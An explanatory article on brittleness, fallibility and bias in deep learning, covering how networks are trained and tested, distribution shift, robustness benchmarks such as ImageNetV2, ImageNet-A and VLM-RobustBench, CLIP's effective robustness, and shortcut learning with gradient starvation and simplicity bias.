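# Brittleness, Fallibility and Bias in Deep Learning: What Persists and Whether It Can Be Fixed

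## What brittleness, fallibility and bias mean, and what would count as solving them

Deep learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. An algorithm tunes a neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers) until its outputs match a large collection of correct answers. These networks sort photographs, read medical scans, transcribe speech and write text. They also fail in three ways that researchers have been describing for more than a decade. Brittleness means that a small or irrelevant change to an input can make the output wrong. Fallibility means that networks make mistakes on ordinary inputs, often with no sign of doubt. Bias means that they can work less well for some groups of people than for others, or describe those groups differently.

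People disagree about whether these problems are going away. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "solved" and "still" to mean different things, and both words are hard to define without knowing how training works.

### How a network learns

Imagine a network that reads chest X-rays and reports whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output is one score for "collapsed" and one for "not collapsed". The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare them to knobs that set how the machine turns inputs into outputs. Before training the knobs sit at more or less random positions and the scores are worthless. Training then repeats a loop:

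1. Feed in some X-rays for which doctors have already supplied the right answer, the label.
2. Compute the loss, a single number that grows with the distance between the network's scores and the labels.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and go round again.

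With weights $w$, loss $L$ and a small step size $\eta$, each round replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla_w L$. If raising a weight would increase the loss at a rate of 0.3, and the step size is 0.01, that weight goes down by 0.003. Each round changes all the weights at once. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system had hundreds of millions of them, and large models now have far more.

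Nothing in this loop restricts the network to features of the lungs, so it can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease. The loss is also an average over the training examples, so mistakes on a rare kind of patient raise it very little.

### What a test set measures

A low loss on the training X-rays is weak evidence that a network will work on new ones, because a large network can memorise its training data. Developers therefore hold back some labelled X-rays, the test set, and count the network's mistakes on those. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses ordinary statistics to work out how far to trust that count. For a fixed network and $n$ fresh examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Estimating the true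 error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about 10,000 examples. That figure relies on a large-sample approximation, and a stricter inequality that holds for any sample size requires roughly 15,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples. These figures assume that nobody has used the test set to choose the network. If a team tries twenty networks on the same examples and keeps the best, its choice depends partly on luck, and the measured error rate tends to be lower than the true one.

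A bigger assumption is that future X-rays come from the same distribution as the test X-rays, meaning that the kinds of patient, scanner and disease appear with the same probabilities in both. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states that without this assumption, or another about how the old and new data relate, we can conclude nothing about performance on the new data.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* shows why with an artificial case in which everybody swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight. The pictures look the same but every label is reversed, and no test on the earlier data could have predicted the change. The chapter also gives a more realistic case, a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used blood from university students as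 the healthy samples. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption without detecting the disease, and it would also have scored well on a test set drawn from the same samples.

Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use a distribution shift.

### Language models and post-training

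A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this to write whole paragraphs. The training loop is the one above, and the label is the next token in the text. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Pretraining means running this loop over an enormous body of text.

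Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because its training text includes lists of questions. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and its developer's rules. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of invented facts in language models, divides post-training into two processes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. People write these pairs or, as *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) notes, other models generate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers score or compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights to increase the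 predicted reward.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as reasons for the second process that example responses vary in quality and that imitating them captures people's finer preferences poorly. Still, the reward is a prediction of what reviewers like. Reviewers may reward accuracy where they can check it, but a wrong answer that looks right can earn the same score as a correct one.

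The same-distribution assumption is also less clear here. A model that reads X-rays in a hospital will at least receive X-rays, but it is hard to say what a representative sample of chatbot inputs would be, because people can type whatever they choose.

### Three failures, and how they run together

Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change to the input that should not matter, or that a person would cope with. Sometimes the change is an accident, such as a new scanner. Sometimes it is deliberate: an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model errs while a person sees no relevant difference. Fallibility is error on ordinary inputs, above all error that the system does not signal. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. (Statisticians also use "bias" for an estimate that is off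 on average, and engineers for a constant added inside a network. Neither sense has anything to do with groups.)

The failures are quite easy to tell apart in an example with invented numbers. Suppose three companies sell software that reads X-rays, and a hospital tests each product on the same 1,000 of its own X-rays, half from men and half from women, with 100 collapsed lungs in each half. The hospital then buys a new scanner and repeats the test on a matching set of patients. The new scanner's images are slightly brighter, which gives the hospital's radiologists no trouble.

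| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,000 ordinary X-rays | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Those errors made with stated confidence above 95% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors on 1,000 X-rays from the new scanner | 82 | 300 | 21 |
| Collapsed lungs missed among 100 men, old scanner | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Collapsed lungs missed among 100 women, old scanner | 10 | 2 | 14 |

Reader A is fallible. It errs on 8% of routine cases, and a doctor who double-checks only the doubtful ones will miss most of its mistakes. Reader B is brittle. It appears to be the best of the three, but its performance drops when the scanner changes. Reader C is biased. It misses seven times as many collapsed lungs in women as in men, a disparity that can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 98%. All three make some errors on ordinary X-rays, so the distinction between them is a matter of degree. Comparing missed diagnoses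 across groups is only one way to measure unequal treatment, and the formal criteria of fairness do not all agree.

In real systems, one cause can produce all three failures. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A network being trained to detect collapsed lungs can lower its loss by detecting the tube. The tube is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

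Suppose a training hospital X-rays 100 men and 100 women with a collapsed lung, and 800 healthy patients. When the X-ray is taken, 80 of these men and 50 of these women already have a drain, and no healthy patient does. A network that detects only drains misses 20 men and 50 women, so its miss rate differs by sex even though sex was never an input. Its accuracy on the hospital's own test set is still 93%. In an emergency ward that X-rays patients before treating them, the same network misses every collapsed lung. It still reports about 92% confidence in "not collapsed", which was justified in the training hospital, where 800 of the 870 patients without a drain were healthy.

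Chest drains are a known shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists them alongside surgical markings on skin and the make of an MRI scanner. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) suggests that a real gap in chest X-ray classification performance between male and female patients arises in much the same way, because the shortcut features are more common in one sex than in the other.

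Shortcuts don't explain all bias, so a developer who removed every shortcut might still have a biased model. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) introduced a direct test for shortcuts and found cases of unequal performance that shortcuts did not explain, including a dermatology model that performed unequally by age. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including conditions that look different in different groups, poorer labels, and gaps in the data.

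### Four yardsticks for "solved"

Suppose next that a company announces that it has solved one of these problems. It could mean at least four things.

Solving these problems could mean achieving a low average error rate. Most of the field's public tests, or benchmarks, measure this. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how much the justification for a new method depends on beating the previous best benchmark score. Training also reduces the average error. This average is a sensible measure when inputs are routine and mistakes are about equally serious.

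Solving these problems could mean closing a gap, either between the system and people or between one group of people and another. An average can hide such a gap. If errors per 100 patients fall from 10 to 2 for men and from 10 to 8 for women, the average over equal numbers of each falls from 10 to 5, but a gap of 6 opens between them. A company could also close the gap by making its system worse for men, though few people would call that a solution. Comparisons with people can mislead too, because a system and a person can score alike on a test and perform very differently outside it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists as a standard complaint that test scores are most misleading when they are used to compare machines with humans. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats resistance to attack as a measure of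 progress towards human abilities that is separate from ordinary performance.

A more demanding claim is that the worst case a determined search can find is harmless. The searcher needs limits, or the problem is hopeless (anyone can defeat an X-ray reader by painting the X-ray black), and researchers call the stated limits on what an attacker may change and know a threat model. For a network $f$, an input $x$ with label $y$, and a permitted distance $\epsilon$, one common form of the measure is

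$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For each ordinary input, the formula takes the highest loss that any permitted alteration $x'$ can cause, then averages these losses over all inputs. Without the "max", it would be the ordinary average loss.

Because of that one change, one measure can improve greatly while the other stays the same. Suppose last year's X-ray reader got 100 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong and this year's gets 20 wrong. Suppose also that, in both years, a search that can alter each pixel's brightness by at most 1% finds a wrong answer for 990 of the 1,000 images. The average error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, but accuracy under attack is still 1%. The company can correctly advertise 98% accuracy while a security researcher correctly reports 1% for the same product.

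Both figures can be true because the damaging alterations almost never happen by chance, so they hardly affect the average. Ordinary testing is bad at finding them for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. If that system handled a million images a day, it would fail by accident about once in three years, which many users would accept. But someone who has found an input that makes it fail can cause the failure whenever they like.

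Some researchers think the worst case is too strict a standard when nobody is attacking. Robey (2022) argues in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that training against the worst case can be overly conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy, and proposes an intermediate standard, robustness to most alterations instead of all of them. This seems reasonable for a scanner that drifts out of adjustment, but it would offer little protection against a person looking for the alterations that still cause errors.

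Finally, the company could mean that it has a proof. A search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. A proof removes that doubt, but only for the exact statement it proves. For example, a proof that no change of up to 1% in any pixel alters the answer for one X-ray doesn't cover an X-ray taken with the patient at an angle. Learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, a bound on the difference between the error rate on the training data and the true error rate. According to Dive into Deep Learning, such guarantees for deep networks would require perhaps trillions of examples, so practitioners mostly do without them and measure the error after training. Such a bound also applies only to the average error on data from the same distribution, so it would not cover the 990 images.

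### What it means for a failure to persist

"Still" is nearly as ambiguous as "solved". The weakest claim is that the same models still fail. This is unsurprising, because a network's weights don't change unless someone retrains it, but it matters to a hospital that bought its X-ray reader four years ago and has no plans to replace it. We can't infer from it what developers can build today.

A stronger claim is that new models fail in the same way. Supporting it requires running the same kind of test on the new models, because a failure rate measured on models from several years ago is no evidence about their successors. New questions are better than the original ones, because published test questions end up in training data and a new model may pass an old test by having memorised it.

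The third possibility is that the failure returns in a new form. Suppose the maker of the tube-detecting reader masks the tubes in all its training images, and the retrained network learns to rely on the rails of the beds in which the sickest patients lie. The old test, with tubes, would now show the problem as completely fixed, even though the network still relies on a feature that lowers the loss and has nothing to do with lungs. This is probably the most interesting of the three claims, but also the easiest to abuse, because any mistake can be called a new form of an old one if the description is loose enough. The claim is convincing when the person making it names the shared mechanism and predicts where the failure should appear next, so that a test can prove them wrong.

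## Errors on data that differ from the training data

When a hospital moves its X-ray reader to a new ward, the data can change in three ways. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. In covariate shift, the probability of meeting a given image, $p(x)$, changes, but the probability of each diagnosis given the image, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. This can happen when a scanner produces brighter images. In label shift, the frequency of each class, $p(y)$, changes, but the images within each class look as they did before. In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes. The overnight swap of "cat" and "dog" was an extreme case. A milder one would be radiologists deciding that a sliver of air too thin to treat no longer counts as a collapsed lung.

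Label shift is easy to underestimate because the network behaves as before. Suppose a network catches 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. In a trauma unit where 500 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, 450 of its 475 alarms are correct. In a screening clinic where only 10 of 1,000 patients have one, 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are correct.

Moving a network to a new real-world setting usually involves a mix of these changes. The image tests below mostly isolate covariate shift, in which the pictures change but the meaning of each label stays fixed. The changes they test also differ from deliberate attacks, which target a particular network. A new scanner, for example, alters its images in the same way whichever network processes them.

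### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photographs. Its standard version, which has 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark in computer vision for most of the 2010s. Researchers spent years tuning networks against the same test images, which raised the worry that the networks had been fitted to those images in particular.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether classifiers generalize to new data by building a new test set with the original procedure. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet photographs, so that the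 team could measure their selection frequencies too. For each class, the team then drew ten new photographs with matching selection frequencies, and they removed mislabelled ones by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

Every model was less accurate on the new ImageNet test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning dominant in image recognition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

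Chance can't explain a drop this large on 10,000 images. Overfitting to the old test set doesn't fit well either. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the latest models should have gained little on the new photographs. Instead the ranking of models barely changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

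An extra point on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. (Recht and colleagues concede that reuse of the test set could have cost every model the same amount, which would leave no trace in the slope.)

The remaining explanation is the choice of photographs. The team drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. On photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy fell by an average of only 3.2 points, compared with 11.8 on the matched set. On the ten most-picked photographs per class, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The labels were correct in all three sets. A data-cleaning detail that few readers of a benchmark paper would notice therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks (the standard image networks of the time) in the study.

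The networks did worse partly because the new photographs are harder. Ten votes per image is a noisy measure, and some mediocre photographs probably reached the target frequency by luck. But Recht and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, where networks lost between 3 and 15 points of accuracy. People's average accuracy did not change significantly on the images that gave the networks most trouble, so the networks' losses look like brittleness, at least on CIFAR-10.

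### Odd angles, simulated snow and hand-picked failures

Three other tests from around the same time use pictures that differ more from ImageNet's. ObjectNet, by Barbu and colleagues, shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, consists of ImageNet test photographs that a program has damaged with noise, blur, fake fog and snow, or heavy compression, at graded strengths. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled photographs and kept, unaltered, the ones that ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) puts human accuracy on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images at about 90%.

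In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including these tests. Results on ObjectNet were much like those on ImageNetV2. Models were less accurate than on ImageNet, and their ImageNet accuracy predicted their ObjectNet accuracy, with a straight line accounting for 95% of the variation between models. Borji had questioned some of ObjectNet's labels but still found a substantial loss of accuracy after allowing for them.

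On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the score expected from guessing among its 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. So a test built from one network's mistakes was very hard for networks of that generation, but the next generation quickly did better. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. Swag is a commonsense test that its creators filtered in the same way. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A very low score on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence of a lasting problem.

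### Accuracy on the line, and effective robustness

It is odd that dozens of networks with different designs should fall on one line. Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of how it could happen, with a warning that it is only an illustration. Give network $j$ a skill $s_j$ and each photograph a difficulty $\tau$. The network classifies the photograph correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, a function that turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy on the whole set is

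$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the scores on either test set gives a linear function of skill, so the transformed scores on one test set are a linear function of those on the other.

Suppose the second test set is harder by an amount that lowers every network's accuracy by 0.5 on the probit scale. A network with 84.1% accuracy on the first set moves from 1.0 to 0.5, which is 69.1%. One with 97.7% moves from 2.0 to 1.5, which is 93.3%. The better network loses about 4 percentage points and the weaker one loses 15, but only because the better network started with higher accuracy. Both handle the change equally well.

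A smaller drop therefore doesn't show that a model copes better with unfamiliar data. Taori and colleagues deal with this by comparing each model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta$ be the line through standard models, so that $\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$ is the predicted accuracy on shifted data. Effective robustness is the surplus:

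$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, which puts it exactly on the line given earlier. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a rescaled axis, so their figures would differ a little.) A team retrains it with a new robustness technique, and it then scores 78% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 66.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model at 78%, so the technique's effective robustness is about +1.6 points. But the technique also lowered ImageNetV2 accuracy from 68.6% to 68%, a change of −0.6 points that Taori and colleagues call relative robustness. A technique is useful only if both numbers are positive.

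In 2020, the 86 models with some robustness technique showed little or no benefit on the re-collected photographs. Models trained to resist attacks did better on another test, which scored them on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On one dataset of such frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, meaning they were more accurate than their standard test scores predicted. But relative robustness for the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on these frames than the untreated network. Recht and colleagues had already found that an attack-resistant model's accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test was almost exactly what the trend among other models predicted.

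Resistance to artificial damage did not carry over to ImageNetV2 either. Across the models with a robustness technique or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Corruptions can still help to find the photographs most at risk of failure. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked images by how 44 classifiers responded to digitally damaged copies, then compared the ranking with failures when a camera re-photographed the images from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth contained 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the intact image instead captured 58% and 36%.

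Only more training data helped across several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23. Training on random fractions of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. The amount of data alone didn't seem to explain the gains, and Taori and colleagues suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might.

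### What CLIP changed, and the argument over why

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on pictures and captions from the web to map each picture and its caption to nearby points in a shared space. To classify a photograph, a program writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every class and chooses the one whose point is closest to the image's. This method doesn't require any ImageNet training labels.

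*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used version of CLIP scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 53.9% on ImageNetV2 for an ordinary network with the same ImageNet score, so CLIP's effective robustness is roughly 7 points, more than three times the 2.1 points given above. This version also scores 47.9% on ImageNet-A, where networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 (76%) had scored near zero. Some of that difference may reflect how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images, since there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on different data to repeat ResNet-50's mistakes.

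CLIP was trained on far more images than earlier classifiers, and a wider mix of them, with captions in place of class labels and a different training objective. To find which difference explains its effective robustness, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. If captions were responsible, for instance, adding captions to the same photographs should raise effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the nature of the training data was the cause. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), their experiments ruled out dataset size alone, the training objective and the captions.

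That result may show only that the training data included images like those in the tests. The web is full of sketches, paintings and cartoons, and may well contain some of the test photographs. A network trained on thousands of sketches isn't doing anything new when it recognises a sketch. Taori and colleagues had already found a hint of this. On ImageNet-R, a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, models with extra training data gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, far more than on the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2.

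Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's advantage comes from near-copies of test images in its training data. They took LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed the images most similar to the test sets. Training on the remaining images did not destroy CLIP's advantage, so near-copies do not explain it. The pruning still left most sketches in the training data, because it removed only those similar to images in the existing test sets.

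*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes a stricter separation of training and test data. A classifier first separates natural photographs from renditions such as drawings, reliably enough to build web-scale training sets of only one kind. A CLIP model trained on a huge and varied set of photographs with no drawings should still recognise drawings if its robustness is general, but should do much worse if it depended on having seen them.

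The evidence so far partly supports each side. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes the mixture of non-photographic styles as important to CLIP's generalisation, which supports the deflationary reading for sketches and paintings. The paper's experiments add or withhold chosen styles, and chosen classes within each style. Training on more varied styles helped with styles the model had never seen. But adding a style did not always help with classes missing from it, so a model that has seen sketches of some animals may be no better at sketches of others. Exposure to sketches also can't fully explain the 7 points on ImageNetV2, since those images are ordinary photographs. Variety does seem to matter, although some of the best-known tests no longer involve much of a shift for a web-trained model.

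### What still goes wrong in 2026

CLIP still does poorly on artificially damaged images. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 25.5%, 41 points below its score on intact photographs. Huang and colleagues tried more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model or its predictions using the unlabelled images it receives in use. The best raised that average to 30.9%, while two methods reduced accuracy on damaged images to below 5%. A different method did best on natural shifts, raising the average over four test sets from 57.2% to 63.0%.

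CLIP only matches images to phrases. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, usually by feeding the output of an image network into a language model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models from four families: Alibaba's Qwen, Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, the Allen Institute's Molmo and Google's Gemma. All have between 4 and 30 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The study altered images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three strengths, for 133 conditions in total. The main results below come from 869 multiple-choice questions in MMBench, a test that is hard to pass without looking at the pictures.

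| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy on intact images (%) | Largest loss from any alteration (points) | Alterations that cost over a tenth of accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4) | 88.4 | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 90.2 | 30.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (30) | 90.7 | 29.4 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5 (4) | 86.3 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| InternVL3.5 (8) | 89.1 | 31.7 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5 (14) | 86.6 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
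| Molmo2 (4) | 88.5 | 33.1 | 4.5 |
| Molmo2 (8) | 88.4 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 85.3 | 32.1 | 8.3 |

Most alterations had little effect. At the lowest strength, between 64% and 90% of them lowered a model's score by no more than one point. The heavy losses came from a few that disturb the layout of the image, chiefly crude resizing and a rubber-sheet warp. How bad an image looked to a person did not reliably predict the loss. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but the mildest setting of "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the image networks, most of which cut a picture into small square patches. Warping disturbs the arrangement inside each patch, which darkening leaves intact. They did not test this hypothesis.

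Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9. Some of this drop may not reflect real errors, because the researchers kept the questions and answers fixed, and mirroring an image can change the right answer to a question about left and right.

As the table shows, larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy on damaged images, though they sometimes made fewer errors on them. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model made about a fifth fewer errors than the 4-billion one on both damaged and intact images, so its advantage was mostly general accuracy, not better handling of damage. The 14-billion InternVL model made more errors on damaged images than the 8-billion one.

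Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on changes of meaning rather than image quality. They used ImageNet-A, along with photographs of objects with misleading words stuck on them and synthetic pictures of animals from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". They call all of these natural, although somebody chose the misleading words and a search program optimised the prompts until most of the pictures fooled a classifier. CLIP scored 38.25% on the synthetic animals, a task with only ten classes. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, was the most robust overall. Versions of CLIP with extra training against adversarial examples often did worse than plain CLIP, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding, six years earlier, that resistance to artificial changes transfers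 poorly.

Clear images that contain something irrelevant can also cause errors. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added a true, plainly visible but irrelevant detail to the images in questions from mathematics and general-knowledge tests. People wrote the first 100 edits, an image generator produced the rest in the same style, and human checkers kept the 506 images where the right answer had not changed.

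The distractions reduced accuracy less in newer models. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points and its successor Qwen3-VL lost 1.2, or six images. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.5 and GPT-5 lost 3.6. The newer model in each pair was also more accurate on the unedited images, so part of the improvement may be because more accurate models tend to lose less. Two pairs are also a small sample, and GPT-5 was well behind the strongest models by late 2026.

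Against ordinary damage the newer Qwen model had much less of an advantage. Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of corruption to six general test sets, and Qwen2.5-VL lost 12.3 points on average while Qwen3-VL lost 11.0. (One of the 20 removes the image entirely, so neither figure could be close to zero.)

Training a model to reason at length before answering made it easier to distract. All five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL lost more than the original, between 8.1 and 12.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL lost 4.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the non-reasoning version. The same training had little effect on how well the models handled blur and noise. Sun and colleagues checked the models' answers for mentions of the added detail and found them much more often in wrong answers than in right ones. GPT-5 mentioned it in 9% of its correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones. This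 suggests that many of these models perceived the picture correctly but reasoned from the wrong part of it, though a mention in a wrong answer doesn't prove that the detail caused the mistake.

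## Why networks rely on the wrong features

The X-ray reader that detected chest drains scored 93% on its own hospital's test set. Ordinary overfitting would have lowered that score, because a network that has fitted quirks of individual training examples, such as a smudge on one X-ray, makes more mistakes on examples held out of training. A network that relies on a shortcut still does well on the usual test, because the held-out X-rays contain the same drains.

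In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. A person would go by shape, but position fits the training pictures just as well, and so does the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on held-out pictures with the same layout can't show which of these rules a network has learned. The type of network also matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so it could not have used position here.

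### Why training picks up the easy feature

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard dataset for testing shortcuts. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a new background, and the task is to classify it as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on an ocean or lake and 5% are in a forest. For landbirds the proportions are reversed. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on images with these proportions, but 0% on waterbirds in forests and landbirds on water.

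The loss from the first section shows why training moves towards such a model. If 95 of 100 training images have a matching background, a network that starts by giving each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only the background and gives the matching answer a probability of 0.95, the average loss falls by about 70%, to 0.20.

Learning the background has also weakened the signal for learning anything else. With this loss, each image pushes up the score of its correct answer with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave that answer. At the start, the 100 images push with a combined strength of 50. After the network has learned the background, the 95 ordinary images push with 0.05 each and the five exceptions with 0.95 each, for a total of 9.5. The shape of the bird would help with all 100 images, but the push towards learning it is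 now about a fifth as strong. If the background had matched in every image, the push would have kept shrinking towards zero as the network grew more confident.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The researchers produced it deliberately by brightening every training picture of a dog and darkening every training picture of a cat. The trained network then classified unaltered test pictures by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that the effect occurs in an idealised case with two classes, two features and an extremely wide network. If the features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small experiment in the same paper, the data were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the two classes, and the network then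 ignored one of its two inputs. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard precautions against overfitting made no difference.

All this depends on which feature the network learns first, which tends to be the simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature. ("Bias" in the title means a tendency of training, not unfair treatment of groups of people.) In one of the paper's datasets, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard networks scored 100% by using the digits. Swapping the photographs at random had almost no effect on their outputs, although a network can score 95.4% using the photographs alone.

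The preference for simple features can lower accuracy even when the test data are like the training data. The digits gave the right answer, but Shah and colleagues also built data in which the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features was always right. Networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. With that feature removed, they scored 100%. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training fixed the problem.

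These datasets are artificial, and the complex features in the second one were bands of numbers that alternated between the classes, which are nothing like the shape of a bird. But *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder preference for simple features on Waterbirds, where trained networks depended on only a few combinations of the available inputs. This preference helps when the simple feature is the right one, because ignoring weaker patterns protects a network from overfitting. Suppressing it everywhere could therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

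### Textures and hospital tokens

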